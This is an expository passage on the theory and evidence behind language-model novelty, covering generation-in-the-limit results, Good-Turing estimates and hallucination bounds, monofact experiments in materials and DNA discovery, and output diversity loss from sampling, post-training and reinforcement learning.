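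The theorem refutes the general claim that examples alone cannot support correct new output. But 11 is a very minor novelty, because the program only produces unseen members of a set whose rules are fixed. In Boden's terms, this is exploration at best.

The player who says 11 and 12 is also playing safe, since she never names a number below the lowest she has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tendency in their algorithm, which becomes more and more cautious as it runs and may end up producing strings from only a small part of the language. They left open whether an algorithm could be both correct and broad.

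*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for most collections of candidate languages, a program cannot both avoid mistakes and be broad, if "broad" means that its possible outputs eventually include every unseen string in the language. The proof covers a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. In the number example, a program with full breadth would have to be able to output −4 before seeing it, which is a mistake if the set starts at −3. Both goals become achievable when the program also gets examples of strings outside the language, such as being told that −4 is wrong. The paper suggests that feedback in post-training could provide such examples.

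A more modest goal is to cover half of the language. Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that a program can always be correct and still cover at least half. They measured this as the program's share of the first n strings in a fixed order, as n grows. Half is the best possible guarantee when the opponent reveals one string for each one the program produces, because the opponent can claim about half of them first. If the program could produce nine strings for each one the opponent reveals, it could guarantee 9/10.

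A program can have high average coverage and still leave large gaps. For example, a program could cover every positive whole number except the 11 numbers from 1,024 to 1,034, the 21 numbers from 1,048,576 to 1,048,596, and so on, with ever longer gaps that are ever further apart. It would cover nearly 100% of any long run of numbers starting from 1, but its gaps would have no maximum length. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) proved in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* that for some collections of languages, every program that is eventually correct must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost empty. If nearby strings are texts with similar meaning, such a region could be a topic or a style that the model hardly ever produces.

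How severe this problem is depends on the collection of candidate languages. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) worked out the best achievable local coverage for each language when the strings lie along a line, and showed that it can take any value from zero to one half. In that case, one program can achieve the best value for every candidate. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as they do inside a language model, there may be no such program, because doing as well as possible if one candidate is the true language can mean doing worse if another is.

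*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies programs that may keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. This makes it possible to generate from some collections of languages that are otherwise impossible to generate from, but only collections too large to put in a list. For other collections, the program covers a vanishing share of the language however many errors it is allowed.

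These results show that a cautious model may write only correct text and still leave out whole regions of it, so correctness alone doesn't guarantee variety. But they are worst-case results, which assume an opponent who picks the order of examples to cause trouble. Nobody arranges the web to mislead a model, so the results don't show that any real model has such gaps.

### How much the training data missed

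The number game doesn't involve probabilities. To say how often a model should write something new, we need to estimate how much its training data left out. I. J. Good published a simple way to do this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose that 20 people post what they had for lunch. Six had the soup at one café, four had the pizza at another, three had a curry, two had a salad, and five had lunches that nobody else mentions. What is the chance that the next post reports a lunch that is not among these? The Good-Turing estimate is the share of posts whose content occurs exactly once:

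5/20 = 25%.

We can see why by taking out each post in turn and checking whether the other 19 contain the same lunch. Only the five one-off lunches are new. The 21st post is in much the same position as each removed post, so it should be new about a quarter of the time. The probability that the next post is something absent from the sample is called the missing mass. The error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of posts.

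Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to false statements. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nothing else in the training data could show whether that is true. Most such facts appear only once, which makes them monofacts. Facts are counted by meaning, so a reworded fact does not count as a new one.

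Their result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have that same probability on average in real text. Good prediction pushes a model toward this. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

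rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Suppose that among a million lunch posts, half are monofacts, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are a billion possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are then 0.0000003 and 0.007, so at least 49% of the lunch posts the model writes will be false. This is because a calibrated model has to give unseen lunches about as much probability as they have in reality, which is half. It can't distinguish the unseen lunches that happened from the far larger number that didn't, so almost all of that half goes to false ones.

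The theorem assumes, for simplicity, that every training statement is true, each document contains at most one statement, the model writes without a prompt, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent book titles, which usually appear many times in training data, or to get comparisons such as 572 < 120,523 wrong, because those follow a rule. They also note that post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration.

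Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a simpler condition behind the theorem. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If a model is calibrated and the missing mass is large, innovation is unavoidable. A model that predicts its source well must therefore produce statements that were not in its training data, contrary to the low-loss argument. In the same setting, innovation leads to false statements with high probability. Collecting more data does not remove them as long as the model innovates, and the only sure way to avoid them is to repeat the training data.

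### Discoveries next to falsehoods

In Kalai and Vempala's setting a model can almost never discover anything, because an unseen truth looks exactly like an unseen falsehood. For lunches that is realistic. For science it isn't, because a chemist can see that some untested compounds are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore changed this one assumption. They divide all possible statements into three bands:

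- The observed band contains the statements in the training data.
- The frontier contains unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling. Each has a chance of being true between α and β.
- The arbitrary band contains all other unseen statements. Almost all of them are false, and nothing in the data marks out the true ones.

A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. If a model's frontier statements have an average chance γ of being true, then for every falsehood there it produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries. Since γ lies between α and β, this ratio lies between

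α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a model makes at best one discovery for each falsehood and at worst one for every nine. Safer guesses improve the ratio, but the discoveries become more like what the data already imply. On this account, a model that never wrote a falsehood would have to avoid the frontier entirely.

The monofact rate then limits how many discoveries to expect. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a ceiling and a floor for the probability that a model's output is a discovery:

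discoveries ≤ β × (μ + c + e₁)

discoveries ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c − s − e₂)

- μ is the monofact rate, which estimates the missing mass. A calibrated model cannot put more probability on the frontier than the unseen truths really have.
- c is the calibration error. It raises the ceiling and lowers the floor, because a badly calibrated model may write too many or too few new statements.
- ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that lands in the arbitrary band, where it is almost always false.
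- s = 3e^(−m)/δ is a small correction. The number m is larger the rarer true statements are in the arbitrary band, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- e₁ = √(3 ln(3/δ)/N) and e₂ = √(6 ln(6/δ)/N) allow for luck in drawing the N training documents.

With a million documents, the last three corrections are tiny. Leaving them out, and taking α = 0.1, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.05 for illustration, the bounds come to:

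| Monofact rate | Floor for discoveries | Ceiling for discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 1.75% | 22.5% |

The two ranges overlap a great deal, so a model with a lower monofact rate could still make more discoveries. The ceiling is also always at least β/(α(1 − ρ)) times the floor, or 10 times the floor in this example. Nobody knows α and β for a real science, and Uzunoglu and colleagues say both are hard to estimate. The bounds assume that the model never gives a frontier statement exactly the same probability as one it has read. The theorems make it plausible that monofacts help, but showing that they do requires experiments.

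### Two sciences, eleven monofact rates

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In the materials task, a model has to give a crystal's exact formula from a list of its chemical elements, target properties such as stability, and the positions of its atoms without their identities. The training materials come from a November 2024 version of the Materials Project database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the DNA task, a model has to find the single change to a 200-letter sequence that produces a specified pattern of activity in three kinds of human cells. The DNA data came out after both models' original training cutoffs.

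Here "monofact" has a looser meaning than in the theory. A material counts as one if no other material in the training set consists of the same elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so neither would count if both were in the set. A DNA sequence counts as a monofact if it shares no more than 150 letters with any other. The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. Each model first learned to answer directly from 10,000 materials or 20,000 sequences, then trained on 4,000 examples that included reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

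A test answer counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded one exactly. The models had either one try or 16, and with 16 a single match was enough. Discoveries rose with the monofact rate in both sciences, for both models, before and after the reasoning examples, and with either number of tries. For gpt-oss-20b after both stages, with 16 tries at each material, the rates were:

| Monofact rate | Recovered with atom positions | Recovered without them |
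|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain of 6.5 percentage points with atom positions is several times the standard error of 1.1. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The effect is moderate, since the model trained only on familiar element combinations, without any monofacts, still recovered more than a fifth of the materials.

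Uzunoglu and colleagues checked several other explanations. A set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, so variety alone might have led to the extra discoveries. They therefore built sets of 10,000 materials that all covered 5,000 combinations, with monofact rates from 0 to 40%. At 0%, each combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still rose with the monofact rate, and they did so at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning led to more discoveries at any given rate, but it did not close the gap between the training sets.

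Training on the same data three or five times removed the effect. Extra passes helped when the monofact rate was low and hurt when it was high, which was also when calibration error grew most. The bounds predict this, since a larger calibration error c lowers the floor and cancels the benefit of a higher monofact rate μ. Models trained only on DNA did much worse at materials, and the monofact rate of their DNA data made no difference. When the researchers mixed DNA data with materials data, a higher monofact rate in the DNA part generally improved performance on materials, though unevenly.

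On unseen materials from the same 2024 version of the database, more monofacts led gpt-oss-20b to produce more unseen formulas, both right and wrong, as the theory predicts. The result on the 2025 test materials fits the theory less neatly. There, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were already unseen at every monofact rate, and a higher rate made more of the new answers correct. The theorems don't explain this more favorable result, because they concern data from the same source as the training set. The researchers attribute the difference to the change in the data between 2024 and 2025, and found that the two sets contain the elements in quite different proportions.

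### Repetition and rare items

If this account is right, formulaic text does have a drawback, because in a training set of fixed size, every statement that repeats a familiar one takes the place of a rare one. A low monofact rate means the source would produce little that isn't already in the training set, and a calibrated model will mostly repeat what it has seen. A high rate means much is still unseen, and the model assigns more probability to unseen statements.

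But the monofact rate counts statements, whatever their wording. A thousand different theorems would count as a thousand monofacts even if they all used the same stock phrases, and rewording one old opinion a thousand times would add none. The high counts of stock phrases in Vilkaitė's corpus are therefore weak evidence about the capacity for discovery. Copies also distort the rate, because Good-Turing assumes independent draws. If a program posts each of the 20 lunches a second time, the monofact rate falls from 25% to zero, but the chance that the next person had an unlisted lunch doesn't change. Removing copies before training makes the estimate more reliable.

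Allen-Zhu and Li found that highly repetitive text did not harm a model's rarer knowledge. This seems to contradict Uzunoglu and colleagues, but Uzunoglu and colleagues swapped rare items for familiar ones in a set of fixed size, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li added repetitive text and kept the number of useful items the same. Developers who train on trillions of tokens are mostly in Allen-Zhu and Li's situation, so the formulaic part of the web may harm their models less than the monofact experiments suggest.

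Rare items also have to contain some pattern to be useful. The random biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment were full of monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data), but they crowded out useful knowledge. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' terms, a list of serial numbers has no frontier, because no unseen serial number is more plausible than another. The theorems also describe a model that writes without a prompt, whereas a chemist's question directs the model to chemical text. The rate of monofacts among statements about chemistry should therefore matter more than the rate in the whole collection, but the experiments varied only the fine-tuning data and did not test this.

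Exact recovery is strict because a formula that meets all the requirements but isn't the recorded one is scored as wrong, so the models may have proposed usable materials that were not counted. The test is lenient in other ways. Each question is built around an answer that is already known, and the atom positions come from the target material, so a chemist looking for an unknown material would not have them. Given only the list of elements, the best version of gpt-oss-20b recovered 13.9% of the materials in 16 tries. The models also did not choose the question, which Wolf considered the most important part.

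The 16 tries also gave the model an advantage. In that elements-only test, it produced nearly 14 different formulas per question on average, and the researchers could pick out the right one because they had the answer. A chemist with those formulas would have to find out which, if any, was worth making.

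## How sampling and post-training narrow what a model says

In the materials experiment, a model tried each question 16 times, and the extra tries helped because the answers differed. But a chatbot asked the same open question twice often gives nearly the same answer. Formulaic training text may be partly responsible, but post-training and the sampling settings developers use also make outputs more alike. Researchers can estimate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained versions at the same settings.

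### Temperature and truncation

Suppose someone asks a model for a story idea, and the model assigns five ideas, A to E, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A real model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the arithmetic is the same if each idea is one token. Sampling directly from these probabilities produces idea E about once in 50 tries.

A setting called temperature, T, changes this. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

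new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the program squares them, so a token one-tenth as likely as the most likely token becomes one-hundredth as likely. Near 0 the program almost always picks the most likely token, and above 1 the probabilities become more even.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. The common version, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and drops the rest.

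| Idea | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 44.4% |
| B | 30% | 30.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| C | 20% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| D | 8% | 2.2% | 13.8% | 0 |
| E | 2% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0 |

Developers accept the loss of D and E because many unlikely tokens are mistakes. If a model drew a wrong token once in every 100, a 500-token answer would contain about five, and the model would have to continue from each of them. But a word can also be unlikely because few writers would have thought of it, and the program can't distinguish such a word from a mistake because it uses only the probability.

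### How a preference becomes a near-certainty

In preference training, people or other models judge a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred ones more probable. In the standard mathematical description, each output y has a reward, r(y). Pursuing the reward alone could damage the model's other abilities, so many methods add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They look for the probabilities π that maximize

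average reward − β × Σ π(y) log (π(y)/π0(y)),

where π0 is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when π and π0 are the same and grows as they move apart. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the solution:

π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Each output's base probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that A, the most familiar of the five ideas, earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.25. The factor for A is e⁴, or about 54.6, and the factor for the others is 1. So

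- A has a weight of 0.40 × 54.6 = 21.84,
- the other four together have a weight of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.60,
- and A's new probability is 21.84 / (21.84 + 0.60) ≈ 97%.

Idea E falls from 2% to 0.09%, or from once in 50 tries to about once in 1,100. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, idea A would end at only 64%. Real training only approximates this solution.

The same paper proves that every output the base model could produce keeps a probability above zero. Top-p sampling can still remove some of these outputs. With a threshold of 90%, it would keep only A, which has a probability of 97%, and drop the other four ideas, which together made up 60% of the base model's outputs.

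The formula raises the probability of whichever idea earns the reward, familiar or not. If E had earned the reward instead of A, its probability would have risen from 2% to 53%. The narrowing toward familiar ideas therefore depends on what the raters like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the narrowing to a "typicality bias", raters' systematic preference for familiar text over novel alternatives.

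### Base models against their post-trained versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, although 7 was its most common answer too.

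In one experiment, language models played hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability they gave each hiding place and searched the most likely one. A player who chose at random would escape about 86% of the time. The base model with 70 billion parameters escaped in 75.5% of rounds, and Meta's post-trained version in 31%.

A test closer to creative work used four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with five poems per topic from the base model and five from each of two post-trained versions. Paid raters made 720 comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the raters' favourite on one, and the most pleasant on none. Its typical poem ranked low in preference, at a median of 10.5 out of 15. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences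 would reward pleasant poems, as the typicality argument predicts. With only 60 poems, this is modest evidence.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those with similar wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the post-trained version's formed 3.58. But the questions came from a test of truthfulness, so some of the lost variety may have been false answers.

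Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage of its post-training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, using the same sampling settings throughout, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

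| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of variety came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. Two other AI models had written Think's examples, so Olmo was learning to imitate just those two. The developers made Instruct by fine-tuning the already narrowed Think model on examples from a wider range of models, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output to draw their examples from several models.

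Some of the lost variety was useful to lose, because it consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one set of coding problems. The versions that kept 93% of the variety got only 50–61% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 93% for Think.

Stories showed the sharpest trade-off between variety and an AI judge's preference. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while the final versions' stories were about as varied as 2.6. Yet the judge preferred the post-trained stories in more than 97% of comparisons. During post-training, Think's wording became more varied while the content of its stories became more alike, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the narrowing.

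### Sameness within one model and across many

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, then sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 post-trained models. They counted two answers as different if someone who had read one would gain from reading the other, and trained a small model to apply this rule. This model agreed with people on 79% of test pairs. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, partly because their answers were worse. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave 6.74 different answers, but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also counted quality.

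Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves. They named eight different cars when asked for the best one to buy in 2023. GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that the paper prints. The researchers suggested names such as Oolong, Teazle and Greg for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, while GPT-4o kept to variations such as "Silver Mist" and "Luna Mist". The eight worked or studied at the same university, so answers from a wider group would probably have varied more.

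Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots and drew 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They scored similarity by converting the answers to lists of numbers, as Dolezal and colleagues did with web pages. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and some to a weaver.

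Jiang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so truncation probably caused some of the sameness. When they switched to a temperature of 2 and a different form of truncation, 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) later questioned what these scores mean in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the sameness persisted, at least in models released before late 2026.

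But Schaeffer and colleagues found that a similarity score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave a figure like the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, a length and a style, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains after this correction.

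They also had Claude Fable 5 label the content of the 750 answers about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many rarer comparisons, such as a candle, a glacier and a calligrapher, also appeared, mostly in answers that offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, which made it a favourable example for the original claim.

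### Shorter tails in ordinary prose

The narrowing also affects how models build sentences. For *Domain Regeneration* (*Findings of the ACL*, 2025), Ju, Blix and Williams had models continue human texts from the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of a news story, or only the title of a question from a forum for simple explanations. They then compared millions of continuations with the human originals on five measures, including reading difficulty and how deeply phrases are nested inside one another.

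The spread was narrower in text from Llama models than in human text in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and text type. In 12 combinations, the human texts had a long tail of unusually complex cases, and the models cut it in 9 of those. The tail would include rare constructions such as sentences with a clause as their subject ("That she had left surprised him").

The averages moved too. The models' news and Wikipedia articles were mostly more complex than the originals, and their simple explanations tended to be simpler. So the models exaggerated each kind of text instead of writing an average of everything in their training data. They also added tidy endings, such as calling A "an important and versatile letter" at the end of a Wikipedia article about it. Ju and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature did not cause the narrowing. All their models had been through post-training,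 so it is unclear how much of the narrowing was already present in the base models.

### The average person, the best people and the group

A model that gives the same decent answer every time can score higher than most people and still add little to a group's ideas. Suppose 100 people think of uses for a brick, and judges score their ideas from 1 to 10, with an average of 5 and a best score of 9. A model that always suggests the same use, which scores 7, does better than the average person but worse than the best. If all 100 people ask the model instead, the average rises to 7, but the group has only one idea and loses the one that scored 9.

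In the alternate uses task, a common test of divergent thinking (the ability to come up with many different ideas), people think of uses for an object such as a brick. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023). The chatbots did better than people on average, partly because many people gave some poor ideas, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' ideas. These were 2023 chatbots, so the comparison with the best people is out of date. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published a study whose title states its finding, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*.

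Psychologists at Pennsylvania State University compared working with an AI chatbot to working with another person. *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), an interview with two of the researchers, describes how 68 pairs of people and 72 people with the chatbot took turns listing uses for objects (the alternate uses task) and writing a story. Two people together listed about 10 uses per object, while a person and the chatbot listed about 12. The AI's ideas seemed more original at first, but they were about 13 words long, compared with about 3 for people's ideas, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

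Across the whole study, ideas from the human-AI pairs were much more alike than ideas from the human pairs. The design could explain part of this, since the 68 human pairs contained 136 different people, while the 72 people in the other group all worked with one chatbot. But the people's own ideas also covered a wider range with a human partner than with the AI, and the gap grew as they went on. The researchers suggest that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI. The study did not compare a model working alone with individual people.

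### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask again in the same conversation. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Telling the models to give unique answers and rewording the question each helped only a little. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models gave answers about as varied as the eight people's.

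More specific instructions seem to help more. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would say and then avoid it. The share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the labelling model could not classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the new metaphors.

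Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A program then draws one answer according to those probabilities. In the five-idea example, a post-trained model that writes one idea at a time gives A 97% of the time, but a list of five different ideas has to include others. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match its internal ones.

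The measured gains from verbalized sampling are uneven. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as, or worse than, a simple prompt asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the possible range by the paper's measure, and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%.

*GENIE* (2026) tested several remedies on stories, using models to compare plot, setting, characters and other features with those of thousands of other AI-written stories and scoring novelty from 0 to 1. Verbalized sampling raised novelty by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the feature, but its stories were about 100 words long, against about 500 for the others, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Asking for a different story each time raised novelty by 0.01 to 0.03. Blending the predictions of a base model and its post-trained version clearly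 improved only the setting, by 0.02. Deliberately rewriting a story from another point of view raised its score on that feature by about 0.35.

Other researchers change the training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward the single best output, and the penalty for moving away from the base model only limits this effect. If A earned a reward of 1 and the other four ideas each earned 0.9, training without a penalty would end with A every time. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability, which makes outputs appear in proportion to their rewards. A would then appear about 22% of the time (1/4.6).

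*PRISM* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answers on demand. The paper reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a model learns little from trying the same solution repeatedly.

### Repetitive base models

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models probably learn this sameness in pretraining, not post-training. In their experiments, fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify the convergence of a model's answers but could not introduce it. Base models also became as repetitive as post-trained ones when given suitable prompts. This seems to contradict *The Alignment Tax*, which attributes the sameness to post-training and rules out pretraining.

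The two results are compatible if a base model continues the kind of text its prompt suggests, as in the example of the unusual thinker's notebooks. Many kinds of text could follow a bare question, but a prompt that looks like a conversation with an assistant suggests an assistant's answer, and such answers are much alike. Recent base models may have learned the style of these answers partly from AI-written pages, so a repetitive base model is not necessarily evidence about human writing.

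A model's favourite answer seems to come from pretraining. The number 7 was already the base model's most common answer, and people asked for a random number tend to pick 7 too. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Post-training and truncation then turn a favourite that might have appeared 40% of the time into one that appears nearly always. The sameness of chatbots' answers is therefore weak evidence that pretraining lost the rarer ideas. In NoveltyBench, models gave other answers when asked for something different each time.

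Nobody has measured how often people choose the river when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues paid a small group of people online to answer three prompts, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

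## Reinforcement learning and search with a checker

Preference training makes familiar answers more common because raters tend to like them. A checker, meaning a procedure that reliably distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, does not favor familiar answers. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, an unusual method gets the same reward as a standard one. Developers can use a checker to train a model or to search its outputs for a good one.

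### Rewarding what works

One round of the usual training method, for a model learning to solve mathematics problems, goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program works out how each attempt did relative to the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
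4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.
5. The slightly changed model tries the next problems.

Suppose one attempt in eight is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is about 2.6 for the correct attempt and about −0.4 for each failure. The model never sees a worked solution and learns entirely from text it wrote itself.

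If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem provides no training signal, so a model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. A solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance appears in a group of eight only 0.8% of the time, so the model would need about 125 groups, on average, to succeed once.

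After that, a rare solution can spread quickly. If each update doubled its odds, a solution that started at odds of 1 to 999 would reach a probability of 51% after ten updates and 89% after thirteen. Real updates vary in size, and they change how the model handles other problems. A habit such as checking a result can therefore spread from one problem to many, as long as the model already does it occasionally. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in Countdown.

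Penalising failures can also bring out rare behaviour. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B for 20 steps on its failures alone, using a variant of the method that leaves the question out of the update. The model then wrote 6.5 times as many reflective steps. Lowering the probability of the usual wrong paths makes other paths more likely. Training this way for too long made the answers excessively long.

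### A thousand attempts

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, have it try many times and keep whatever passes the checker. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 attempts, about 63% in 1,000, and about 99% in 5,000. So a model that nearly always gives the standard answer can still be a good source of unusual ones, if someone can run 5,000 attempts.

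Repeated attempts help only if each has a realistic chance, p, of success. If p is one in a trillion, a million attempts have only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding even once.

The method also needs a reliable checker. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1 bad attempt in 100, a thousand attempts will produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass. An accepted answer picked at random then has about a 9% chance of being right. Training with the same checker would reinforce about ten mistakes for every success.

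### The many-samples test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated sampling to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. If it does, they reasoned, the trained model should solve problems that the original model fails to solve even with many tries. They gave both models up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

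The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training. It shows the percentage solved of 821 difficult competition problems that the researchers had held back.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the score with one attempt per problem, but slightly lowered the score with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code and in mathematics problems with pictures. The base models usually caught up with the trained ones after tens to hundreds of attempts. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more.

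The base model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt varied widely. If it had been 10.2% on every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them with 256 attempts at each. It solved only 69%, so its chance must have been tiny on nearly a third of the problems.

A model can also reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a small result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 school problems right only after training, but its base model solved all 29 when it tried each one 64 times.

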